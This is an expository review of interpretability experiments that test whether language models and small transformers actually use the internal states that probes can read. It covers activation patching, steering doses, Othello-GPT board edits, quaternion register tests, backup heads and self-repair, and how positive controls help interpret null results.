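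*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains from low-dimensional and non-linear projections in a later competition on the same benchmark, though only one team entered this part, with two methods. Better scores from non-linear maps are harder to interpret. Sutter and colleagues (2025), cited by Grant and colleagues, argue that a powerful enough non-linear map can, under certain assumptions, match any algorithm to a network. A high score would then reflect the power of the map more than how the network works.

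Even a linear subspace with a high score may hold the variable for only some prompts. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on colour questions with options labelled by capital letters, then tested them with other labels without retraining. When both prompts used lowercase letters, the model's answer to the recipient prompt matched the donor's position every time. When the donor used capital letters and the recipient used digits, the answer matched in only 45 to 49 percent of pairs, compared with 32 percent without an edit. The model answers such questions correctly 95 percent of the time, so with digits it must also use information about the position from outside the subspace.

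## Testing whether later computation uses the edited value

An edit can produce the predicted answer without changing the value that the network uses in its computation. A token's logit is close to a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream, so adding the right direction late in the network raises the score of a chosen answer, whatever the earlier layers have computed. Copying activity from a donor can do the same if that activity already contains the donor's answer.

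*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested a language model trained with reinforcement learning to choose moves on a board, using 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. The researchers copied the whole residual stream at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. At layer 25 of 28, the model gave the donor board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the edit and 12 with an unrelated donor. The same edit at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. So close to the output, the copied activity may represent the chosen move rather than the board. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities, because either would lead the model to give the donor board's best move.

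A stronger test is to write a value and then vary what the network has to do with it. In the language example, the researcher can do this by changing the table. After an edit from Japanese to Swedish, the answer should be V if the recipient's table pairs Swedish with V, and W if it pairs Swedish with W. An edit that only raised the score of V would fail with the second table. In general, if the edit writes the value *s̃* and the next operation is *m*, the result should be *m*(*s̃*) for every *m* the researcher tries.

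*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method for comparing internal states by how the model responds to operations sampled only after the state has formed. The method uses these later operations because states that produce identical answers can support different later computations. In a blind test on 16 purpose-built networks, it correctly identified the type of internal arrangement in 14.

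### Othello-GPT

The best-known early experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a network trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on C5 still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

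A probe with one hidden layer estimated whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. To edit a square, the researchers used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe reported the new colour. They then took the network's *N* highest-ranked moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the list averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network could not have learned the legal moves for those boards from its training games.

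The effect of editing a square depends on the rest of the board. Suppose that in row 4 the player to move has a disc on C4, the opponent has discs on D4 and E4, and F4 is empty. F4 is a legal move because a disc there would enclose D4 and E4. If an edit gives E4 to the player, F4 no longer encloses anything in this row and should drop out of the model's predicted legal moves. If C4 is empty instead, the same edit should add C4 to the predicted moves, because a disc there would enclose D4. An edit that only pushed the model towards a fixed set of moves could not produce both results.

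Gradient descent computes a different edit for each position, so it might in principle have tailored a push on the output to each board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a simpler edit. They found that the network represents discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for black and white. To edit a square, they added the probe's direction for its new value to the residual stream. The table gives the average number of errors per position:

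| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent | Added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the owner of a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. This suggests that besides using the board, the network has a simpler method for late positions. Board edits still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit.

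Both experiments had to repeat the edit at several layers. Li and colleagues wrote the new value at layer 4 and every later layer. Nanda and colleagues added their direction at all eight layers and found that editing too few left the predictions unchanged. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an edit changed the colour of the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but the readout at the sixth layer showed the original colour again because later layers could still use information from the unedited earlier positions.

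Three of the Othello-GPT researchers later proposed a definition of what such edits test. According to Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, a state has a causal role if some aspect of the output is a function of it:

*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *φ*₂(*g*(*z*))

*z* is the internal activity, *g* reads the state from it, *f*₂ is the rest of the network, *h* picks out an aspect of the output, and *φ*₂ gives the value that the state predicts for that aspect. In Othello-GPT, *φ*₂ turns a board into a list of legal moves. The definition does not cover how actions change the state, which remains future work, and the Othello experiments did not test this either. They rewrote the board at successive layers and measured only the next move, so they do not show that the network would keep the new board and update it correctly after another move.

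### Several squares and several rule sets

In the later paper *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board layout from seven language models trained on Othello, but did not edit it. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited several Othello squares at once and reported almost no errors. However, they again edited every layer, and for each test position they searched over ten edit strengths per square. With two squares, that gives 100 combinations, so the error rate may be lower than a fixed strength would achieve.

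In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of standard Othello and a variant. In the variant NoMidFlip, a move that encloses three discs flips only the outer two, so the same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. Board directions from one game's probe edited the other game's board almost as well as its own, again with edits at all eight layers.

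The network also carried an estimate of which game was being played, along a path from the fourth layer's perceptron through one attention head in the fifth. Chawla and colleagues steered this path before any move had revealed the game. Before steering, moves legal only in the standard game received 0.48 of the probability assigned to moves legal in just one of the two games. Steering in one direction raised this share to 0.68, and steering in the other reduced it to 0.01. Steering a different head in the same layer did not change the share.

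This shows that an edit can select between rule sets, but not that the network then recalculated the board. Adding one direction for NoMidFlip at the fifth layer also shifted the moves, but it hardly changed the readout of the NoMidFlip board, even on squares where the two games disagree. The edit may have changed how the network weighted two boards it already held. For a variant called DelFlank, which removes enclosed discs from the board, however, steering at the second layer both shifted the moves and raised the accuracy of a later DelFlank board readout from 67.1 to 77.4 percent.

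### A register with a known update rule

Shih and colleagues tested whether a network applies the next operation to an edited state, a question the Othello-GPT work left open. They call the part of the activation that holds the state a register, after the small stores that hold a processor's working values. Their models read a starting state and a list of moves, then write the state after each move.

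One version of the task uses the quaternions, a number system with eight basic values: 1, −1, *i*, −*i*, *j*, −*j*, *k* and −*k*. These are the states, and the moves are *i*, *j*, −*i* and −*j*. Each move multiplies the current state from the left, according to the rules

*i*·*j* = *k*, *j*·*k* = *i*, *k*·*i* = *j*, and *i*² = *j*² = *k*² = −1

Swapping two different letters in a product reverses its sign, so *j*·*i* = −*k*. Starting from 1, the move *i* followed by *j* leads to −*k*, while *j* followed by *i* leads to *k*. The order of the moves affects the sign, which is the hidden bit, but not the letter, which is the visible part of the state. The models receive arbitrary symbols in place of the quaternions. A second version of the task uses the eight symmetries of a square, which have the same visible part but a different rule for the hidden bit.

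The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on 3,782 sequences of up to six moves. In the test, the researchers supplied the correct written states up to the current one. They then edited the activation at the token for the hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28, by adding the mean difference for the opposite bit within the 16-dimensional subspace described earlier. The edit did not change the printed token. If the text showed *k*, for example, the edited activation stood for −*k*.

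Let *s* be the original state, *s̃* the edited one, *m* the next move, *h*(*x*) the hidden bit of state *x*, and *ĥ* the bit that the model predicts for the next state. Register agreement is the share of cases in which the prediction follows the edited state:

*R* = P(*ĥ* = *h*(*m*·*s̃*))

Counterfactual update selectivity (CUS) subtracts the share that follows the original state:

CUS = P(*ĥ* = *h*(*m*·*s̃*)) − P(*ĥ* = *h*(*m*·*s*))

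CUS is 1 if the model always computes from the edited state, −1 if it always computes from the original, and 0 if it uses each equally often.

Register agreement was 0.80 for the quaternions and 0.91 for the symmetries, which gives a CUS of about 0.60 and 0.83. Edits of the same rank along random directions, or along directions orthogonal to the register, gave an agreement of about 0.02, because the model almost always continued from the original state. Chance agreement is a second useful baseline, since an edit that only erased the hidden bit would score about 0.50. For the quaternions, the evidence that the edit wrote a new value is therefore the 0.30 by which agreement exceeds 0.50.

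The result depended on training the model to write out each state. Shih and colleagues ran the same test on the original Qwen model and on one fine-tuned with the same sequences to give only the final state, and the edit had no effect beyond chance on either. In all three models, a probe at the edited token read the current bit perfectly, because the token itself contains that bit. The comparison is weak evidence about whether the other two models use their internal state, since they could hardly compute the next bit in the quaternion task. The best probe for the next bit was 53.5 percent accurate in the original model and 51.5 percent in the one trained on final answers, compared with 96.5 percent in the model trained to write each state.

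### Swapping the next move

Register agreement alone could come from an edit that pushes the next bit in one direction. In fact, a steering vector that lay mostly outside the register also produced the target bit in 64 percent of new quaternion cases. The move-swap control therefore keeps the edited state fixed and changes the move that follows. Suppose the text shows *k* and the edit changes it to −*k*:

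| Next move | Next state from *k* | Next state from −*k* |
|---|---|---|
| *i* | −*j* | *j* |
| *j* | *i* | −*i* |
| −*i* | *j* | −*j* |
| −*j* | −*i* | *i* |

After the edit, the next sign should be plus if the move is *i* and minus if the move is *j*. An edit that always pushed towards plus would be right for *i* and wrong for *j*. With *m′* as the alternative move, the score is

*T* = P(*ĥ* = *h*(*m*·*s̃*)) − P(*ĥ* = *h*(*m′*·*s̃*))

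measured only on cases where the two moves require different bits. It was 0.57 for the quaternions and 0.68 for the symmetries. A gap of 0.57 means that the model followed the move it was given in about 79 percent of cases.

The table also shows that reversing the sign of the current state reverses the sign of the next state under every move. This weakens the control, because a mechanism that reversed whatever bit the model was about to write would also pass. Editing the letter would be a better test, because the effect on the next sign depends on the move. For instance, changing *k* to *i* should reverse the next sign if the move is *j* but not if it is *i*. The Othello edits have this advantage, because the effect of changing a square depends on the discs around it.

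### A state that brings its own continuation

The prompt lists all the moves before the model writes any states, so the activation at the current state could already contain the next state. An edit taken from another run might then also insert that run's next state. In the conflicting-continuation control, the researchers inject the activation from a single real occurrence of the edited state, chosen so that its next bit differs from the one the recipient's move requires.

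Suppose the recipient is at *k* and its next move is *i*. The researchers take the activity for −*k* from a run in which the next move is *j*. That run continues to −*i*, with a minus sign. If the injected activity supplies only the state, the recipient should apply its own move and reach *i*·(−*k*) = *j*, with a plus sign. If the activity also supplies the donor's continuation, the recipient should write minus. With *h*_src as the donor's own next bit, the score is

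*L* = P(*ĥ* = *h*(*m*·*s̃*)) − P(*ĥ* = *h*_src)

For the quaternions, the model followed the recipient's move in 79.75 percent of 400 cases and the donor's continuation in 20.25 percent. For the symmetries, the figures were 90.25 and 9.75 percent. An edit using a single real occurrence worked as well as the averaged edit, so the effect does not depend on averaging many examples.

### Later steps and a second model

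Shih and colleagues repeated the main tests on Mistral-7B, a model from a different family, after the same kind of training. The results were stronger:

| Measure | Qwen, quaternions | Qwen, symmetries | Mistral, quaternions | Mistral, symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register agreement | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Move swap (*T*) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Conflicting continuation (*L*) | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

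The Mistral versions without training on written states again stayed near chance, with register agreement between 0.44 and 0.54.

In a further test, the Qwen models wrote their own states instead of continuing from a supplied text. The researchers kept only the runs that were correct up to the edited token, which were 46 percent of quaternion runs and 77 percent of symmetry runs. Register agreement in these runs was 0.66 for the quaternions and 0.90 for the symmetries. The quaternion model failed the test because its score was below the 0.70 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Over the next three states, the edited course led the original by 40 to 47 percentage points for the quaternions and by 70 to 72 points for the symmetries. The final answer followed the edited course in 72 percent of the quaternion runs and 85 percent of the symmetry runs.

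Once the model has written the changed bit as its next state, it can read that bit from its own text at every later step. The persistence of the change in later states therefore shows that the model continues consistently from what it wrote, but not that the original edit remains active inside the network.

### A compact state and a distributed route

The edit needed only one direction for the quaternions and two for the symmetries, far fewer than 16 dimensions. To find how the edited bit reaches the next prediction, Shih and colleagues then blocked 38 candidate components one at a time, including attention links between particular tokens, and measured how much each block reduced the CUS.

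For the quaternions, almost all of the effect depended on a single attention link at layer 22, from the current hidden bit to the position that predicts the next one. Blocking this link reduced CUS from 0.595 to 0.035, and restoring its contribution brought CUS back to 0.595. Blocking a similar link from the visible part left CUS at about 0.59. With the layer-22 link blocked, unedited runs still gave the correct next bit 82 percent of the time, so the hidden bit probably has another way to reach the prediction when no edit contradicts it.

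For the symmetries, blocking the same link removed only 24 percent of CUS, and blocking any other component removed no more than that. Blocking a set of four links removed 68.7 percent on average over ten data samples. The researchers had used two of those samples to choose the set. In the other eight, blocking the set reduced CUS by 0.53, compared with a median of 0.055 for random sets of four links. The links' effects also depend on one another. Blocking only the link at layer 23 reduced CUS by 0.07, but leaving it out of the set reduced the set's effect by 0.26.

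A state can therefore occupy one or two directions while the computation that uses it is spread over several components. A researcher who blocked one link at a time in the symmetry model might wrongly conclude that the network hardly uses the state.

### Networks that do not write out the state

In the register experiment, the state has an unusually clear location because the models learned to write it after every move, and the edit took place at the token where the model prints it. The task is also artificial, with eight states and an exact rule. Networks trained only on final answers may organise the computation differently.

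The looped transformers of Liang and colleagues follow chains of relations but were not trained on the intermediate entities. One type keeps the current entity at a fixed position at the end of the input. When the researchers replaced the activity there with activity from another example, the network applied the original example's next relation to the other example's entity, including at steps beyond the longest training examples.

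A second type passes the entity along from one relation's position to the next. Here the donor had a different starting entity but the same relations. On 64 problems with 14 relations, copying the donor's activity at position 5 changed the next entity as predicted in 90.6 percent of cases and the final answer in 73.4 percent. The predicted final answer is the same as the donor's, but the network could not have copied it from position 5, because attention in these networks runs only backwards and the activity there contains nothing about the relations that follow. When the researchers copied activity at position 12, beyond the 11 relations seen in training, the next entity changed as predicted in 56 percent of cases.

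*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a network that produces six internal vectors before its answer instead of written steps. At each step, it must multiply the current value by the next input, add 1 and take the remainder after division by 50. If the current value is 13 and the last input is 5, the answer is 16. An edit that changes 13 to 7 should change the answer to 36. Swapping in activity from another run changed the answer mainly when the swap was made just before the six vectors or at the first two of them. Swaps at the later vectors had almost no effect, although the intermediate value was readable from all six. In problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable, so most of the states that the rule defines were not there to edit.

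A network may also track a state without computing it after every step. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied language models that follow a list of moves rearranging objects and report the final order. Some combined neighbouring groups of moves in parallel, layer by layer. Others first computed the parity of the whole list, a yes-or-no property, and then worked out the rest in a similar way. To find the order after eight moves, a network of the first kind can combine moves 1 to 4 and moves 5 to 8 separately and then join the results, without computing the order after move 5. An edit to the order after move 5 would have no target in such a network, so its failure would not show that the network does not use the order of the objects.

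## When the readout moves and the behaviour does not

An edit can change a readout as intended and still leave the network's answer almost unchanged. The network may not use the state. But the edit may also have been too small or in the wrong place, or other parts of the network may have masked its effect.

### Similar readouts, different answers

Mazaheri found such a gap in the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B, using the language tables. The passages come from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in many languages. The model's answer is whichever of the table's four letters it scores highest.

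The readout is a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation at layer *l* affects the residual stream after the last layer. It uses a matrix of derivatives averaged over many texts:

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ]

To read an activation *h*ₗ, the lens multiplies it by this matrix, then applies the model's own final normalisation and output weights *W*:

readout = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

The percentile and logarithmic measures described earlier are both based on the rank of a language's name in this readout. Because *J*ₗ is an average, the lens estimates what an activation usually promotes, which may differ from what it promotes in a particular prompt.

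The lens readout depends strongly on the task. For one Korean passage, "Korean" ranked first at layer 42 when the model had to give the symbol for the language, but 6,349 tokens ranked above it when the model had to say whether the passage contained a question mark. This difference doesn't by itself show how much the model uses the language in each task.

To test that, Mazaheri took 80 pairs of prompts and copied activity from donor to recipient at layer 39 in three ways: the whole residual stream, the attention output alone, or a single attention head's part of that output. On the logarithmic measure, copying the stream moved the readout towards the donor's language by 1.83, and the two smaller edits moved it by 1.63 and 1.68, so the three shifts were within 12 percent of one another. Copying the stream also raised the predicted letter's lead over the unpredicted wrong letters by 2.56, but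 the smaller edits raised it by only 0.35 and 0.44, a difference of up to 7.4-fold.

Copying the stream made the model switch to the predicted letter in 29 of the 80 pairs. Copying the attention output did so in one pair, and copying the single head did so in none. Across pairs, the size of the readout shift was only weakly correlated with the size of the shift in the answer (0.08 to 0.27). All these figures come from one assignment of donors to recipients, and some of the smaller effects in the study changed when the assignment did.

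The attention output is only one contribution to the residual stream. Copying it adds the donor's language but leaves everything that lower layers have written about the recipient's prompt, and later layers may rely on both. However, copying many contributions together still had much less effect than copying the whole stream. When Mazaheri copied all 14 attention and perceptron outputs from layers 36 to 42, the predicted letter's excess over the other wrong letters was 2.5 percentage points, within the noise. Copying the residual stream at layer 42 gave an excess of 42.5 points on the same pairs.

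### Installing a value and keeping it

A value can also disappear between the edit and the layers that would use it. To measure this, a researcher has to read out the value at a different layer from the one edited. A readout just after the edit shows whether the edit installed the value, and one much later shows whether it survived.

Mazaheri copied the residual stream at one token in 100 pairs, at various layers, and always read the donor's language at layers 46 to 51. The table also includes readings taken three to five layers above the edit in a separate set of 120 pairs, and the behavioural effect in 150 pairs. The behavioural edits covered twelve tokens, and the ranges come from three donor assignments.

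| Edited layer | Readout 3–5 layers later (logarithmic) | Readout at layers 46–51 (percentile rank) | Excess of predicted letter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | −0.02 | 0.005 | none detected |
| 36 | 0.44 | 0.045 | 7 to 11 |
| 39 | 1.91 | 0.087 | 30 to 40 |

The late readout levels off at about 0.089 for edits at layer 45. Relative to that level, about half of the value survives when the edit is made at layer 36 and nearly all of it at layer 39, while an edit at layer 33 leaves a trace indistinguishable from zero. Edits start to affect behaviour at the same depth at which the value starts to survive, which suggests that the answer depends on the value lasting.

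Mazaheri favours the explanation that later layers re-derive the original language from the passage, which they can still do because the edit replaces activity only near the end of the prompt. Editing at an early layer leaves more layers in which this can happen. But the edit's effect would also disappear if later layers overwrote the edited value for some other reason, if normalisation weakened it, or if it did not fit the surrounding activity.

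Blocking attention to the passage after an early edit could separate these explanations, but Mazaheri did not run that test. Replacing the last twelve tokens of the passage added almost nothing to the effect of the original edit, but this test was too weak to separate them because the rest of the passage still showed the original language.

The donor's language was not readable even three to five layers above the edit at layer 33, so the copied activity may never have held the language in a form that later layers could use. The evidence that a value was installed and then partly lost is much stronger at layer 36.

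### Readable early in training, inert under steering

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a readable variable begins to affect the answer. The study covered four kinds of task and six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, with eight checkpoints per size. Xun used a linear probe to read the target variable at one site in the residual stream, then steered at the same site along the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. To measure behaviour, Xun subtracted the highest logit of any other token from the logit of the designated answer.

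By step 1,000, the probe separated the two classes almost perfectly at every model size, scoring at least 0.990 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The answers of the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, scored 0.524 on the same scale at step 1,000 and 0.909 at the end of training. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect of steering was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions of the same length. Four of the five exceptions were negative effects in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was a positive effect in the largest model at step 8,000, which was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would fall outside that two-standard-deviation range by chance.

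The size of an edit of length 1, relative to the activation it changed, varied greatly during training. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so the edit was about 26 times the typical size at the start and less than half of it at the end. The early negative effects may come from pushing the model far outside its natural range, while at the end the edit may have been too small to replace one value of the variable with the other.

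Xun answers this objection by reporting that the effect stayed flat at all the strengths tested. However, the paper does not list the strengths or compare them with the size of the whole activation. The test with random directions does not rule out an intervention that was too weak either, because such an intervention would have no effect along the random directions or the probe's direction.

The measurement was also too coarse in the larger models. A typical random edit changed the score by 0.029 logits in the second-largest model and 0.033 in the largest, while the largest average effect of the probe's direction anywhere in the study was 0.016. Effects smaller than this noise are unresolved by Xun's own rule.

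Even so, the measured effects are tiny. If they grow in proportion to the size of the edit, raising it from 1 to 2.16 would increase the largest effect to about 0.035 logits, which would rarely change an answer. The study is good evidence that a small push along a probe's direction at one site does little, but much weaker evidence that the models do not use the variable, especially at early checkpoints, where they could hardly do the tasks.

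### Dose, direction and site

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a sharp threshold in the effect of an edit, reported in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. When asked for JSON, a common data format, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped its output in code-block marks. They added a direction taken from the model's output weights at layers 20 to 25. This direction pointed from the token that opens a code block to the brace that opens plain JSON. Below a strength of 2.5 the marks always remained, and above 3.5 they always disappeared. None of 100 random directions of the same size removed them.

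An edit of length 1 would therefore have seemed to have no effect, although the effective dose was only 0.6 percent of the activation's size. The comparison with Xun is not exact, because Galeone and colleagues counted changed outputs, and a logit score can change even when an edit is too weak to change the output.

The main experiment used questions about invented places and events, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Gemma made up an answer about 70 percent of the time, yet from layer 5 onwards a linear probe separated invented entities from real ones perfectly. Adding the difference between the two class means, a direction that detected invented entities, made the model refuse less often instead of more.

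A different detection direction, built from the output weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", had a weak effect, reducing made-up answers to about 40 percent at a strength of 15. Because this direction raises the scores of cautious words directly, its effect may depend little on the model's internal record that an entity is unfamiliar.

Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the output weights for words such as "cannot". Its cosine with the cautious-opening direction was only 0.12. They rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal and tried it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. The rotation may have contributed little, because in an earlier comparison on 20 invented entities the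 model refused 18 times with the rotated direction and 17 times with the original.

The intervention strength also has to suit the model. The same kind of direction needed a strength of 15 in Gemma, 5 in a Qwen model and 1 in a Llama model. Shih and colleagues measured strength relative to the natural difference between two conditions, which gives a common scale. A null result is more informative at the full difference than at a small fraction of it, where it is weak evidence.

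Behaviour can also start at a limit, where it can move in only one direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered a model along a truth direction on trials involving a "rival", which the model never answered truthfully without steering. At doses up to 8.6 percent of the typical activation size, it still gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials per dose. This puts the underlying rate of truthful answers below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But because the rate was already zero, the test could not have detected a push towards falsehood.

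A readout is also a poor guide to where an edit will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe was accurate at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, but the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) found that a probe on a vision-language model could tell above from below with 94 percent accuracy, while the model itself answered spatial questions correctly 59 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). Editing layers 20 to 24 together recovered far more of the missing accuracy than editing any one layer, and the best direction for the probe was not the best one for the edit.

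Removing a probe's direction can still change behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the whole direction at layer 20 changed the model's behaviour on 18.1 percent of statements, compared with 0.7 percent for a random set of features.

### Backup copies and repair

Even a well-placed and large enough edit can fail if the network holds the same information elsewhere. The standard example is GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the logit for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and that removing the three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

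A researcher who tests one component at a time could conclude that neither the main heads nor the backups matter. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of removing a head grows once the main heads are gone. This measure scored 0.941 at picking out the known backups, while the best measure taken from the intact network scored 0.665, where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect. The method needs a set of main components to start from. For a latent state held in several places, the equivalent is to edit the suspected copies together.

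*The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed one attention layer of a language model, found that another layer made up for it, and gave this kind of compensation its name. Compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained why backups develop.

Some of the compensation is simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream by its size. Removing one component's output can shrink the stream, in which case the rescaling enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this could explain around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though the amount varied greatly.

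Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is already going on before the edit. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons with a dose *λ*, where 1 is the original signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 writes the opposite value. They then measured how much a later component supported the original verdict:

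*E*(*λ*) = *own* + *γλ*

Suppose *own* is 1 and *γ* is −3. In the unedited network, *E* is −2, so the component opposes the verdict. When an edit removes the signal, *E* rises to 1, and the component looks like a backup that has just switched on, although its rule hasn't changed. When an edit writes the opposite value, *E* rises to 4. Such a component weakens the effect of an edit because it opposes whichever value the earlier neurons carry.

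Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. This supports the view that the opposition is always present rather than triggered by a disruption. However, the evidence comes mainly from one kind of true-or-false question, answered in a single token, and does not rule out backups that are almost inactive until the main components fail.

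Models can also recover from steering partway through a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the topic of a question. In 3.8 percent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. A test that scored only the end of the response would miss the effect on its beginning.

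### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Backup copies are one case of a more general problem, which is that the effect of editing a component depends on the state of the others. Suppose two components each hold 1 in run X and 0 in run Y, and the output is 1 if either component holds 1. Copying one component from Y into X changes nothing, because the other still holds 1. Copying it from X into Y changes the output from 0 to 1. If the output requires both components to hold 1, the results are the other way round:

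| Output is 1 if | Effect of copying Y into X | Effect of copying X into Y | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| either component holds 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| both components hold 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the difference as

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

The natural indirect effect is the change in output when a researcher copies a component's activity from the run on the altered prompt into the run on the original prompt. Copying in the other direction gives the pure indirect effect. A researcher who runs only one of these tests may miss a component that the other would find.

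In the "Mary and John" task, one of the three main heads had a pure effect of 2.575 logits and an interaction of −2.281, so the usual test measured an effect of only 0.294. Groups of heads interact too. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 logits, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact and hurt by 1.08 when its outputs had been replaced.

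The size of the interaction depends partly on how much the two runs differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how the two tests ranked GPT-2's heads by importance. The correlation between the rankings was 0.919 when the prompts differed only by a swap of names, and 0.509 when they differed more. A closely matched donor therefore reduces the problem, although it can hide a component whose role is the same in both prompts.

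An interaction might also explain why Mazaheri's 14 copied outputs had so little effect. The outputs came from the donor, but they joined a stream that was still the recipient's. If later layers need the outputs and the earlier stream to agree, replacing either one alone would not be enough. Mazaheri notes that outputs substituted together may also be inconsistent with one another.

### What a positive control rules out

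A positive control is an edit that should change the behaviour if the experiment works. When it does change the behaviour, some explanations for a null result elsewhere in the same experiment become much less likely.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, built a positive control into their main test. They trained small ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. With *D* as the position of the digit, counting from 0 on the right, the answer is

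*y* = ⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To find digit 2 of 500 in base 7, for instance, one computes 7² = 49, divides 500 by 49 to get about 10.2, rounds down to 10 and takes the remainder after division by 7, which is 3. Three networks trained from different random starting weights answered 99.83 percent of new questions correctly on average.

The networks appeared to follow these steps when examined with linear probes. At the token that holds *D*, the probes recovered *B*ᴰ perfectly and explained 96 percent of the variance in *N*/*B*ᴰ, while a linear formula applied directly to *N*, *B* and *D* explained only 25 and 50 percent, respectively. However, several of the quantities were already highly readable before training, so the architecture and the input format could account for much of the probes' success.

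Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions take from the *D* token. An attention head reads earlier tokens through keys, which determine how much weight each token gets, and values, which hold the content each token passes on. At every layer, the researchers replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the *D* token with those from a donor.

| Donor differs in | Original answer (%) | Donor's answer (%) |
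|---|---|---|
| *N* only | 100 | 0 |
| *B* only | 100 | 0 |
| *D* only | 0 | 99.84 |

If the answer positions were reading *N*/*B*ᴰ from this token, a donor with a different *N* or *B* should have changed the answer. The result for *D* shows that the edit reached the answer positions and was strong enough to change the behaviour. The null results for *N* and *B* are therefore good evidence that this route carries the digit's position, not the quotient.

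The conclusion applies only to this route. The networks might still compute the quotient at the answer positions. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there. A search for the most important attention links found that *N*, *B* and *D* reached the answer positions largely by separate paths. With only about a fifth of the possible links kept, the networks still answered 93.4 percent of questions correctly.

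How much a positive control rules out depends on how closely it resembles the edit that failed:

| Positive control | If it works, it argues against | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State the new value in the prompt | A network that cannot carry out the later step | Any fault in the edit |
| Steer a different behaviour in the same model | Faulty editing code | A wrong dose, direction or site for the state being tested |
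| Replace the whole activation at the same place, in the same pairs | A measure that cannot detect a change, or a place with no influence | Copies, repair or interactions that weaken a smaller edit |
| Change another variable along the same route | A blocked route or an edit that is too weak | Use of the tested state through another route |

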